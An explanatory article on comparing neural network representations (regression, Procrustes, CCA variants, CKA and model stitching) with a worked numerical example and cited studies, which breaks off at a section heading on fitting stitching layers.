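# Measuring Representation Similarity Between Neural Networks: Linear Maps and Higher-Order Knowledge Consistency

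## What does it mean for two networks to have similar representations?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, often called neurons, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer. A layer's activations form the network's representation of the input at that layer. Training adjusts the weights between layers until the outputs are good, but it does not specify what the activations in the intermediate layers should be. Two networks that start from different random weights can therefore reach about the same accuracy with intermediate activations that look nothing alike when compared number by number. Some of this difference may arise because one network responds to something in the input that the other misses, and some may be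 only a difference in coordinates, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature. Measuring representation similarity means distinguishing these two kinds of difference.

Researchers often want to know whether an interpretation of one network applies to another. One such interpretation is that a particular direction in a language model's activations governs whether the model refuses a request. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps between 11 language models and used them to transfer refusal directions. With maps fitted on ordinary questions, a transferred direction had on average 54% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. Adding 32 unlabelled prompts, half of them harmful, raised this to 102%. But networks can be much less similar in some layers than in others, which is a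 reason for caution. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) report that one common similarity score, averaged over 91 pairs of language models, was 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the layers after the point where a simple classifier could begin to tell whether the model would answer correctly.

Researchers also compare networks to study training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models with different random starts first converge, then diverge, then slowly reconverge, though smaller models never reconverge. Engineers who compress a network, or distil it by training a "student" network to imitate a "teacher", can check whether the new network preserves the original's inner representations as well as its answers. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026)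 makes this comparison for language models stored at low numerical precision. Liang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond*, look for faulty features, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) searches for features found in only one of two language models, as a safety check on new releases. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists ask the same question about brains, but according to Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, the fields exchange so little that they repeat each other's work.

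### The activation matrix

To compare two layers, a researcher runs both networks on the same N inputs. A layer with D units produces D numbers for each input, which together form a matrix with N rows and D columns. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as this activation matrix. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. Some layers, such as those of convolutional networks for images, produce a grid of activations for each input, which can be flattened into one row.

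The rows of the two matrices correspond because the inputs are the same, but the columns don't correspond and may differ in number. Each matrix also depends on the inputs as much as on the network. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted their maps only on school mathematics problems, the transferred refusal direction kept about 2% of its effect.

Most methods then preprocess the matrices. Centring subtracts each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs and a constant offset no longer counts as a difference. Scaling removes differences in the size of the activations. Dividing the whole matrix by one number preserves the angles between rows, but dividing each column by its own standard deviation changes both angles and distances, because a unit that hardly varies then counts as much as one that varies a great deal. Liang and colleagues scale both layers to zero mean and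 unit variance, arguing that rescaling the activations does not affect what the network encodes. Klabunde and colleagues advise caution with such steps, because using one means assuming that some kind of difference is irrelevant.

The simplest way to relate two representations is to fit a map, a function that predicts one from the other, and see how well it does. Let X be the centred matrix of the source network and Y that of the target. A linear map is then a matrix B, and its prediction is XB. The usual measure of success is explained variance, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write in this form:

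R² = 1 − min_B ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix, so the fraction is the share of the target's variation that the best B fails to explain. R² is 1 if the map reproduces the target exactly and 0 if it does no better than predicting each unit's mean. It can be negative on inputs that weren't used to fit the map. Unless the researcher has scaled the columns first, a unit whose activations vary ten times as widely as another's counts a hundred times as much, so high-variance units dominate the sum.

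### Why matching units by position fails

The obvious comparison would set unit 1 of one network against unit 1 of the other, and so on down the layer. Liang and colleagues give a toy case that rules this out. Take a trained network, shuffle the units of one layer, and undo the shuffle in the next. Write x for the layer's activations on one input, as a column of numbers, and W for the weights of the next layer. Let A be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and so reorders a list without altering its entries. The revised layer gives Ax instead of x, and the revised weights are WA⁻¹ instead of W. The next layer then computes

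WA⁻¹ · Ax = Wx,

exactly as before. Suppose three units have activations (2, 0, 5) and a unit in the next layer weights them by (1, 4, −1), which gives 2 + 0 − 5 = −3. Now move the last unit to the front. The activations become (5, 2, 0), the weights become (−1, 1, 4), and the sum is −5 + 2 + 0 = −3 again. The two networks agree on this and every other input, yet their layers disagree here in every position, with a squared distance of 38 between them.

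*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that the order of the units is arbitrary, but the raw distance between a representation and a copy with its units shuffled is zero only in very special cases. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and there is no reason to expect separate training runs to produce the same one.

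Other changes besides a shuffle can leave a network's output the same. Many networks apply a nonlinear function called ReLU to each unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey and colleagues, 2022) identifies the invertible linear maps that give the same result whether they are applied before or after ReLU. The only such maps are permutations combined with multiplying each unit by a positive number. The next layer can undo many more changes if they come after the ReLU. Kornblith and colleagues point out that one can multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse without changing the output. It is less clear than with a shuffle that the two sets of activations are "the same", because a rotated set can contain negative numbers, which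 a ReLU layer cannot produce.

### Invariance and the families of maps

Klabunde and colleagues call a similarity score m invariant to a family of transformations if m(X, Y) = m(φ(X), ψ(Y)) for every φ and ψ in the family, meaning that these transformations leave the score unchanged. Two representations that differ only by such a transformation count as identical under that score. The toy case gives a strong reason to require invariance to permutations. The main disagreement in the field is over which other transformations to include, and the proposals range from strict to permissive.

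| Family of maps | What it may do | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the units | Each unit's responses; all distances and angles between inputs |
| Rotation (including reflection) | Mix units by turning the whole set of points | Distances and angles between inputs |
| Invertible linear | Stretch and shear as well | Whatever a linear readout can recover |
| Nonlinear with k steps | Bend the space, with k nonlinear layers | What is linear in one representation may take k nonlinear layers to recover from the other |
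| Any invertible function | Anything that keeps different activations different | Only which inputs have different activations |

Permutations are a special case of rotations, which are a special case of invertible linear maps. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied these three families within single networks and showed that the answer can depend greatly on which family is used. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and chose two tasks that share no computational requirements. They then looked for two groups of coordinates such that deleting one group harmed only the first task and deleting the other harmed only the second. In networks with a smooth activation function (tanh), they found almost no separation when they could only reorder units (an index of 0.08), but the index rose to 0.37 with rotations and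 0.47 with invertible linear maps.

Liang and colleagues extend the list to nonlinear maps with k-order consistency, where k counts the nonlinear layers in the map and k = 0 is the linear case. Each k defines a predictive family, the set of maps an observer may use to predict one representation from another, and the score is the variance that the best of them explains. The nonlinear families do not define an invariance in the strict sense. The metrics of Williams and colleagues require a family that contains every composition and inverse of its maps, but composing two k-layer maps takes 2k layers, and inverting one may take more than k or be impossible.

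If similarity is scored by the best possible map in a family, enlarging the family can never lower the score, because the best map in the smaller family is still available in the larger one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves this and checks it on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision networks. In every pair, general linear maps with an offset explained more variance than rotations with rescaling, which explained more than rotations alone. However, a flexible map fitted on too few inputs can still do worse than a more restricted one on new inputs.

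Every similarity score therefore corresponds to an entry on this list, even if its users don't state which one. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two representations arrange the same inputs relative to each other, corresponds to rotations and overall rescaling. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the pairs of directions that correlate most, corresponds to invertible linear maps. Almudévar and Ortega found that CKA closely tracks the variance explained by rotation and rescaling (R² = 0.937 across pairs of layers in fully connected networks), although computing CKA doesn't require fitting a map.

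One can argue for ignoring every invertible linear difference between representations because the next layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues object that some of these differences affect training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a representation changes how later training would proceed, but rotating it does not, at least in linear networks. They therefore prefer to ignore only rotations and overall scale. Even rotation can matter in some cases. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", and rotating the axes would remove that meaning.

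### Representations and outputs

Everything so far concerns representational similarity, which is how alike the activations inside two networks are. Functional similarity is how similar the outputs of two networks are, or the outputs produced using two representations. We can compare two classifiers' outputs without specifying which maps are allowed, because each position has the same meaning in both, such as the score for "cat". Klabunde and colleagues observe that a permutation-invariant score would make no sense here, since it would count two classifiers as equal when each was certain of a different class.

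Two networks can have similar hidden representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this exactly for networks with two linear layers, where the output weights can cancel any invertible change to the hidden layer. They could choose weights that arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs for those items correct. The same hidden representation can also serve different functions if the output weights differ.

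Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, though not the reverse. This seems to contradict the previous point because they define function differently from Braun and colleagues. They ask whether two representations hold the same usable information about a task, so that a suitable readout could do equally well on either. Stitching, which feeds one network's mapped activations into the later layers of another, tests this in practice. Braun and colleagues compare what the networks output with their existing readouts, which can differ even when the networks hold the same information.

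### From A to B and from B to A

Explained variance also depends on the direction of the map. Suppose network A's layer has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, and network B's layer has only a copy of the first. A map from A to B explains all of B's variance, but a map from B to A explains only half of A's. Williams and colleagues consider this asymmetry a drawback of using regression to measure distance, because a distance used to group many networks by similarity should be the same in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega compute the score in both directions and keep the lower one, so two representations count as similar only if each can reconstruct the other.

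Liang and colleagues used this asymmetry to compare two image classifiers they had trained to recognise bird species, a weak one (AlexNet, 56.97% accuracy) and a strong one (ResNet-34, 73.09%). They fitted maps in both directions. They define unreliable features as the parts of the weak network's layer that the strong network cannot reconstruct, and the weak network's blind spots as the parts of the strong network's layer that the weak network cannot reconstruct.

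## How do linear maps and related indices measure similarity?

The standard linear scores, which are regression, Procrustes, CCA and linear CKA, all compare two layers using the matrix XᵀY, where X and Y are the layers' centred activation matrices on the same N inputs. This matrix has a row for each unit of the first layer and a column for each unit of the second, and an entry is far from zero when its two units tend to vary together over the inputs. Each score reduces the matrix to one number, but the scores differ in how they rescale the layers beforehand and how they add up the results afterwards.

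For example, consider four inputs that cover all combinations of two features, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1. One network represents each input by the activations (a, b), and another by (a, 0.1b). Both networks store both features, but the second stores b at a tenth of the size. The inputs therefore form a square with sides of 2 in the first network and a 2 by 0.2 rectangle in the second. If the rows of X and Y are the two networks' activations for each input, XᵀY has 4 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

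### Least-squares regression

The R² of the previous section scores the best linear map from X to Y, which is B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. To compare this score with the other indices, it helps to write it in terms of a whitened copy of the source layer, Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2). Whitening mixes and rescales the units until they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. Kornblith and colleagues show that

R² = ‖Q_XᵀY‖² / ‖Y‖².

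An invertible linear change to the source does not affect R², because whitening removes any stretching of the source. Such a change to the target does affect R², unless it is a rotation or an overall rescaling, because R² is the fraction of the target's variance that the map explains. Suppose a source network stores only a. It explains half the variance of (a, b) but 99% of the variance of (a, 0.1b), although it lacks b in both cases. R² between the example's two networks, (a, b) and (a, 0.1b), is 1 in both directions, because one map shrinks the second coordinate tenfold and the other enlarges it tenfold.

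In practice, researchers often add a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights in B, and score the map on inputs not used to fit it. The penalty would make the map from the second network to the first slightly worse, because that map needs a weight of 10. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues knew of no work that had used linear regression to measure the similarity of neural networks, but the method is common in neuroscience. Alex Williams's essay *Mind over metrics* (The Transmitter, 2026) gives the example of Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares AI models with brains by how well regression on the models' activations predicts brain recordings.

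### Orthogonal Procrustes

Procrustes analysis also aligns one layer with the other, but it allows only rotations and reflections:

min_Q ‖Y − XQ‖², with QᵀQ = I.

The best Q can be computed exactly from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which factors XᵀY into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The singular values are the amounts of stretch. Leaving out the stretch gives Q = UVᵀ, and the remaining squared distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. If one layer is narrower, researchers pad it with columns of zeros.

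In the example, no rotation reduces the squared distance between the networks, which is 8 + 4.04 − 8.8 = 3.24. This distance depends on the overall size of the activations, unlike the normalised score ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖), which is 0.77.

Williams and colleagues favour Procrustes because its distance is a true metric. The angle whose cosine is the normalised score (39 degrees in the example) is also a metric. A metric is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. Many clustering methods rely on the triangle inequality, which the usual distances based on CCA and CKA are not guaranteed to satisfy.

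### Canonical correlation analysis and its variants

CCA finds a weighted sum of the first layer's units and a weighted sum of the second layer's units whose correlation over the inputs, ρ₁, is as high as possible. It then finds the next most correlated pair whose sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until there are D pairs, where D is the width of the narrower layer. The correlations ρ₁ to ρ_D can be computed directly as the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, the product of the two whitened layers. The usual score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares.

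CCA whitens both layers, so an invertible linear change to either doesn't affect the score. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced CCA to the comparison of deep networks because this invariance allows it to compare layers and architectures whose units have no natural correspondence. In the example, both correlations are 1, so the CCA score is 1.

The drawback of CCA is that it counts every direction equally, even those with little variance. A layer with hundreds of units has many directions along which its activations hardly vary, and these may be mostly noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA also becomes unstable when some units are nearly redundant, since small perturbations of the data can then change the result.

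Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), the method of Raghu and colleagues, removes weak directions before running CCA. It applies a singular value decomposition to each layer, keeps the strongest directions until they account for 99% of the variance, then runs CCA on those and averages the correlations. Raghu and colleagues tested SVCCA on a 512-unit layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they kept only the top 25 directions that SVCCA found in that layer, the network was nearly as accurate as before, without retraining.

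However, the cut-off can affect what the score measures. In the example, a accounts for 99.01% of the second network's variance, so SVCCA discards b. The score is still 1, but it now depends only on a, so it would be 1 even if the second network did not store b.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, weight the directions instead of cutting them off. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end and found that many of the correlations went on changing well after the network's performance had settled. They took these directions to be noise and concluded that a plain mean usually underestimates similarity. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces it with

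Σ α_i ρ_i / Σ α_i, where α_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|.

Here h_i is the i-th weighted sum of the first layer's units and x_j holds the activations of unit j in that layer, so directions that account for more of the original activations get more weight. In an artificial test with a known shared signal, Morcos and colleagues found that as they added noise dimensions, the plain mean fell, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA hardly changed.

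PWCCA takes its weights from only one layer, so its score depends on which layer is chosen. Because the formula uses absolute values, even rotating the weighted layer can change the score. Squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into the R² for predicting the weighted layer from the other, as Kornblith and colleagues prove. Invertible linear changes preserve the correlations but can alter the weights, so rescaling the weighted layer's units can change the score when the correlations differ. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) nevertheless groups PWCCA with CCA as invariant to every invertible linear change.

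### Linear CKA

CKA compares pairs of inputs and never needs to match units. For each network it forms the matrix XXᵀ, with N rows and N columns, whose entries are the inner products between the activations for every two inputs. An entry is large when the network responds to the two inputs in a similar way. Linear CKA treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

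CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which equals the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY. Comparing all pairs of inputs therefore gives the same result as comparing all pairs of units.

Two inputs in the example that share a and differ in b have an inner product of 1 − 1 = 0 in the first network and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 in the second, so their representations are unrelated in the first network and nearly identical in the second. Linear CKA between the networks is (16 + 0.16) / (5.657 × 4.0002), or about 0.71.

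According to *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), statisticians have known the formula for linear CKA since the 1970s as the RV coefficient. Neuroscientists use a close relative, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which builds a table of distances between inputs for each system and correlates the two tables. The Transmitter's essay notes that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, though researchers routinely treat them as separate tools.

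### How the indices are related

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CCA and CKA in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which a layer's activations vary most. Let u_i be the pattern over the inputs of the first layer's i-th component, scaled to length one, and let λ_i be its variance (up to a constant factor). Let v_j and μ_j be the same for the second layer. Then

mean squared CCA = Σ_i Σ_j ⟨u_i, v_j⟩² / D

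linear CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j ⟨u_i, v_j⟩² / (√Σλ_i² · √Σμ_j²).

CCA and linear CKA both sum the same squared overlaps between components. CCA weights them equally, while linear CKA weights each by the variance that the two components explain. In the example, a contributes 16 to the numerator of CKA and b contributes 0.16, or 1% of the total. Procrustes falls between CCA and CKA because it adds singular values where CKA adds their squares, a difference that *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also describes. In the Procrustes sum, b contributes 0.4 out of 4.4, or 9%.

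The formulas also differ in how much they whiten the layers. CCA whitens both layers, regression whitens only the source, and CKA and Procrustes whiten neither. Some methods fall between these cases. Kornblith and colleagues add a ridge penalty to CCA, which, with suitable normalisation, gives ordinary CCA when the penalty is zero and linear CKA as the penalty approaches infinity. Williams and colleagues similarly connect CCA to Procrustes by partially whitening the layers.

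| Index | Formula | Changes that leave it the same | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression R², X to Y | ‖Q_XᵀY‖² / ‖Y‖² | Any invertible linear change to X; rotation and overall scaling of Y | 1 (both directions) |
| Procrustes, normalised | ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) | Rotation and overall scaling | 0.77 |
| Mean CCA | ‖Q_XᵀQ_Y‖_* / D | Any invertible linear change | 1 |
| SVCCA | Mean CCA on the strongest directions | Rotation and overall scaling; other linear changes only if the same directions remain | 1 |
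| PWCCA | Σα_iρ_i / Σα_i | Overall scaling; any invertible linear change to the unweighted layer | 1 |
| Linear CKA | ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation and overall scaling | 0.71 |

### Is the right answer 1 or 0.71?

The right score depends on the purpose. If a researcher wants to know whether a linear readout of the second network could recover everything in the first, the regression and CCA scores of 1 are correct, because the readout only needs a weight ten times larger for b. These scores also suit someone who plans to transfer a linear probe or a steering direction from one network to the other.

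But the two networks arrange the inputs differently. In the first, inputs that differ only in a are 2 apart, and so are inputs that differ only in b. In the second, the distance for a is still 2, but the distance for b is 0.2. In the second network, b would therefore have little effect on a nearest-neighbour search or anything else that depends on distances. Random noise of size 0.2 in each unit would often hide b in the second network but do little harm in the first. Gradient descent on a linear readout of the second network would learn b about 100 times more slowly than a. For questions about distances, noise or learning speed, a score below 1 is more informative.

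Kornblith and colleagues give a further argument for taking variance into account. They found that networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components. An index that ignores all linear changes gives the same score whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones. They also studied Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, in which attention sublayers alternate with feed-forward sublayers. After an operation that rescales each unit, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern in which sublayers resembled others of their own type, and the pattern was consistent across networks. CCA cannot detect this pattern because its scores are the same before and after the rescaling.

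*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* examined rescalings of single units that the next layer cancels. All eight indices it could compute registered these rescalings as differences, which CCA would not have done.

A CKA of 0.71 also doesn't show whether b is faint or missing. If the second network dropped b, CKA would fall only from 0.714 to 0.707, while the R² for predicting the first network from the second would fall from 1 to 0.5. *Contravariance Theory* proves that a linear CKA close to 1 guarantees high Procrustes and ridge-regression scores, but the reverse does not hold. A high CKA is therefore stronger evidence of similarity than a high R², but a low CKA is weak evidence that information is missing.

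### Layers with at least as many units as there are inputs

Ignoring every invertible linear change has a more serious drawback, which Kornblith and colleagues state as a theorem. Suppose an index s stays the same under any invertible linear change to the first layer it compares. Let X and Y be two layers with D units each, recorded on N inputs, and let both have rank N, meaning that no input's activations are a weighted sum of the other inputs' activations. This requires D ≥ N. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every third layer Z.

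The reason is that a linear map with this much freedom can move the N points anywhere. Add D − N further rows to X and to Y so that each becomes a square, invertible matrix, and call the results X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible and satisfies XA = Y. Since s ignores A, it gives X and Y the same score. Y could come from a well-trained network or consist of random numbers, and the index could not distinguish it from X. (Centring uses up one dimension, so for centred layers the problem already begins at N − 1 units.)

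Regression has the same weakness, but only when the source layer is this wide. A linear map from such a layer can fit any target perfectly on the inputs used for fitting, so a researcher has to score the map on new inputs for the result to be meaningful.

Layers this wide are common. Kornblith and colleagues studied an image network whose early layers have 96 channels on a 32 by 32 grid. Each of these layers has 98,304 units, nearly twice the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Scores also rise before a layer reaches the limit. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) analyzed brain scans of people viewing 1,000 images in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. The scans had many more measured points in the brain than images, and the researchers left SVCCA and PWCCA out of that analysis because the scores were systematically too high.

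The theorem does not cover Procrustes or CKA. Both can still distinguish such layers, but their raw scores also rise with width, for reasons given in a later section.

### The layer-identification test

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) observes that, without an outside standard for how similar two trained layers are, one can judge an index only by controls within the comparison itself. Kornblith and colleagues devised one such control. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of the first should be more similar to the corresponding layer of the second than to any other layer of the second.

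They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4%. For each layer of each network, they used an index to pick the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted how often it was the corresponding one. They left out the output layer, so there were nine layers to choose from and guessing would succeed about 11% of the time. For the indices that depend on direction, they added the scores in both directions.

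They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, using the activations for 75,804 tokens (words or parts of words). Each encoder had 12 sublayers, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. They took the activations at four points in each sublayer: after normalisation, rescaling each unit, the attention or feed-forward step, and adding the sublayer's input back in (the residual). The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

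| Index | Convolutional | Transformer: normalisation | Rescaling | Attention or feed-forward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
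| Linear HSIC (CKA without normalisation) | 22.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

The results in the first column did much to make CKA popular. On the convolutional networks, linear CKA was almost always right, while most of the CCA scores were no better than chance. On the Transformers, every index did much better than chance, and mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. All layers of these Transformers have the same width, and there were far more tokens than units. This suggests that the convolutional networks' wide and unequal layers contributed a lot to CCA's failure on them.

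The test shows whether an index ranks layers correctly, but not whether a particular score, such as 0.7, is meaningful. It also assumes that corresponding layers really are the most similar.

More recent tests of more indices have found no index that is best overall. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran 24 indices through six tests on image, language and graph networks. Averaged over the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. One test, similar to the 2019 one, checks whether similarity falls as layers of the same network get farther apart. A perfect score is 1. On a graph network, the language model BERT and the image network ResNet18, in that order, PWCCA scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.11, linear CKA scored 0.89, 0.96 and 0.87, and Procrustes scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.55.

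Wu and colleagues compared how well different indices separate 35 image models into families by architecture and training method. They measured separation as the gap between the average similarity within and between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. RSA (3.95) and linear CKA (3.91) did best, followed by Procrustes (2.96), linear regression (2.09), PWCCA (1.55) and SVCCA (1.02). Among the methods that fit a map, those with more freedom separated the families less well. This result counts against regression only if the families differ in the information a linear map can read out, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be much the same in all of them.

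### Kernel CKA

Linear CKA measures how similar two inputs are by their inner product, but one can use other measures, called kernels. Let K be the N-by-N matrix of kernel values for the first network and L the one for the second, and let H be the matrix that performs centring. Kernel CKA is then

CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Up to a constant, the numerator is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians designed to test whether two sets of variables are independent. With inner products as the kernel, the formula reduces to linear CKA.

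The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the activations for two inputs. The kernel is close to 1 when d is small and close to 0 when d is large. The bandwidth σ sets how small d must be for two inputs to count as near. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance (the 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in the table), so rescaling all the activations does not change the score. Rotating them does not change it either, because the kernel depends only on distances.

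RBF CKA is nonlinear only in how it compares inputs within each network. It does not fit a map from one network to the other, so its score does not show whether a nonlinear function could convert one representation into the other. In the example, with σ set to 0.4 times the median distance, RBF CKA gives the two networks a score of about 0.61, lower than linear CKA, although a simple linear map converts either representation into the other perfectly. Replacing the linear kernel with an RBF kernel therefore does not relax the standard of similarity the way a more flexible map does.

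Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used linear CKA by default, as most later work does.

### Indices in current use

In the papers of 2017 to 2019, researchers largely debated CCA and came to favor CKA. The Transmitter's essay calls linear CKA the "de facto standard" in machine learning, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe CKA as a dominant tool for comparing deep networks. *FlowGenesis* (2026) uses linear CKA on 1,000 test inputs to compare separately trained networks of different widths. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) averages it over all pairs of layers to get one score for two models. Researchers often use Procrustes and RSA alongside CKA, as in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), which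 compares populations of neurons. Gröger and colleagues still include CCA among the indices they examine.

Current work also tends to modify the 2019 formula. With a limited number of inputs, plain CKA is too high, partly because the sum includes each input's inner product with itself. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which compares models that turn scientific articles into vectors, corrects for this and also reports the Procrustes angle. The corrected CKA can be negative when two representations have nothing in common. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) uses √(1 − CKA), which is a true distance.

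*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out that no correction makes CKA exactly unbiased, because its normalised ratio has no unbiased estimator. The paper proposes a distance that omits the normalisation and so keeps differences in overall scale. In its comparison of recordings from several monkeys with several deep networks, ignoring scale, as CKA does, made it harder to rank the pairs correctly by similarity.

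## Can one network use another network's representation?

Stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations, which the similarity indices in the previous section do not show. A researcher freezes the weights in the early layers of one trained network (the source) and the later layers of another (the receiver), then trains a small stitching layer to convert the source's activations into input for the receiver's later layers. The researcher then measures the combined network's accuracy on new inputs. If it is about as accurate as the receiver was with its own early layers, the source's representation contains the information that the receiver's later layers use, in a form that the stitching layer can convert. One such success does not show that the receiver's representation contains the information in the source's, as Almudévar and Ortega prove and a later section explains.

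The stitching layer is usually affine, which means a linear map plus a constant offset. In a convolutional network, it applies the same map at every position of the grid. For the 96-channel layers of the previous section, this map has 96 × 96 = 9,216 weights, while a general linear map between all their units would have almost ten billion. A map this small cannot fit every target, so stitching largely avoids the problem that regression has with very wide layers. In a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes each patch as a token, the stitching layer applies the same map to every token.

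### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers and called the resulting networks "Franken-CNNs". They kept the later layers of AlexNet and replaced its early layers with those of three other networks in turn. The first was trained on ImageNet, the large set of labelled photographs also used to train AlexNet, the second on photographs of places, and the third on a mixture of the two.

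AlexNet's error on ImageNet was 43%. When Lenc and Vedaldi passed another network's activations to its later layers without converting them, the error rose above 99%, as expected if the networks use different coordinates. A stitching layer fitted after the first convolutional layer brought the error back to 43% for all three sources. With the stitching layer after the fifth and last convolutional layer, the error was 50% for the ImageNet source, 52% for the mixed source and 65% for the places source. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and interchangeable, while the fifth is more specific to the task.

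Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned stitching into a general method for comparing networks. They define the stitching penalty as

penalty = min_s L(A_late ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A).

Here r is the source's early layers, s is the stitching layer and A_late is the receiver's later layers, applied in that order. A is the whole receiver, and L is the error on test data. A penalty of zero means the receiver works as well with the source's early layers as with its own, and a negative penalty means it works better with the source's.

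Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, using several convolutional architectures and a vision transformer. They could stitch each pair at every depth they tried, with penalties of at most about 3 percentage points. They conjecture that this holds for almost any two networks with the same architecture and the same kind of training data, and call this property stitching connectivity.

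They also stitched networks that had learned their features from ImageNet without labels into a network trained with labels, and the penalty was at most about 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, linear CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. Some stitches improved the receiver. Early layers trained on 25,000 images made a network trained on 10,000 images more accurate, and early layers from wider networks improved narrower ones. This wasn't guaranteed, since the better network could have learned features that the weaker network's later layers couldn't use.

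To check whether the stitching layer could learn the task by itself, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained source network with random weights. The penalty was high, especially at deeper layers. When they also retrained all of the receiver's later layers, the test could fail to distinguish a trained source from a random one.

### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

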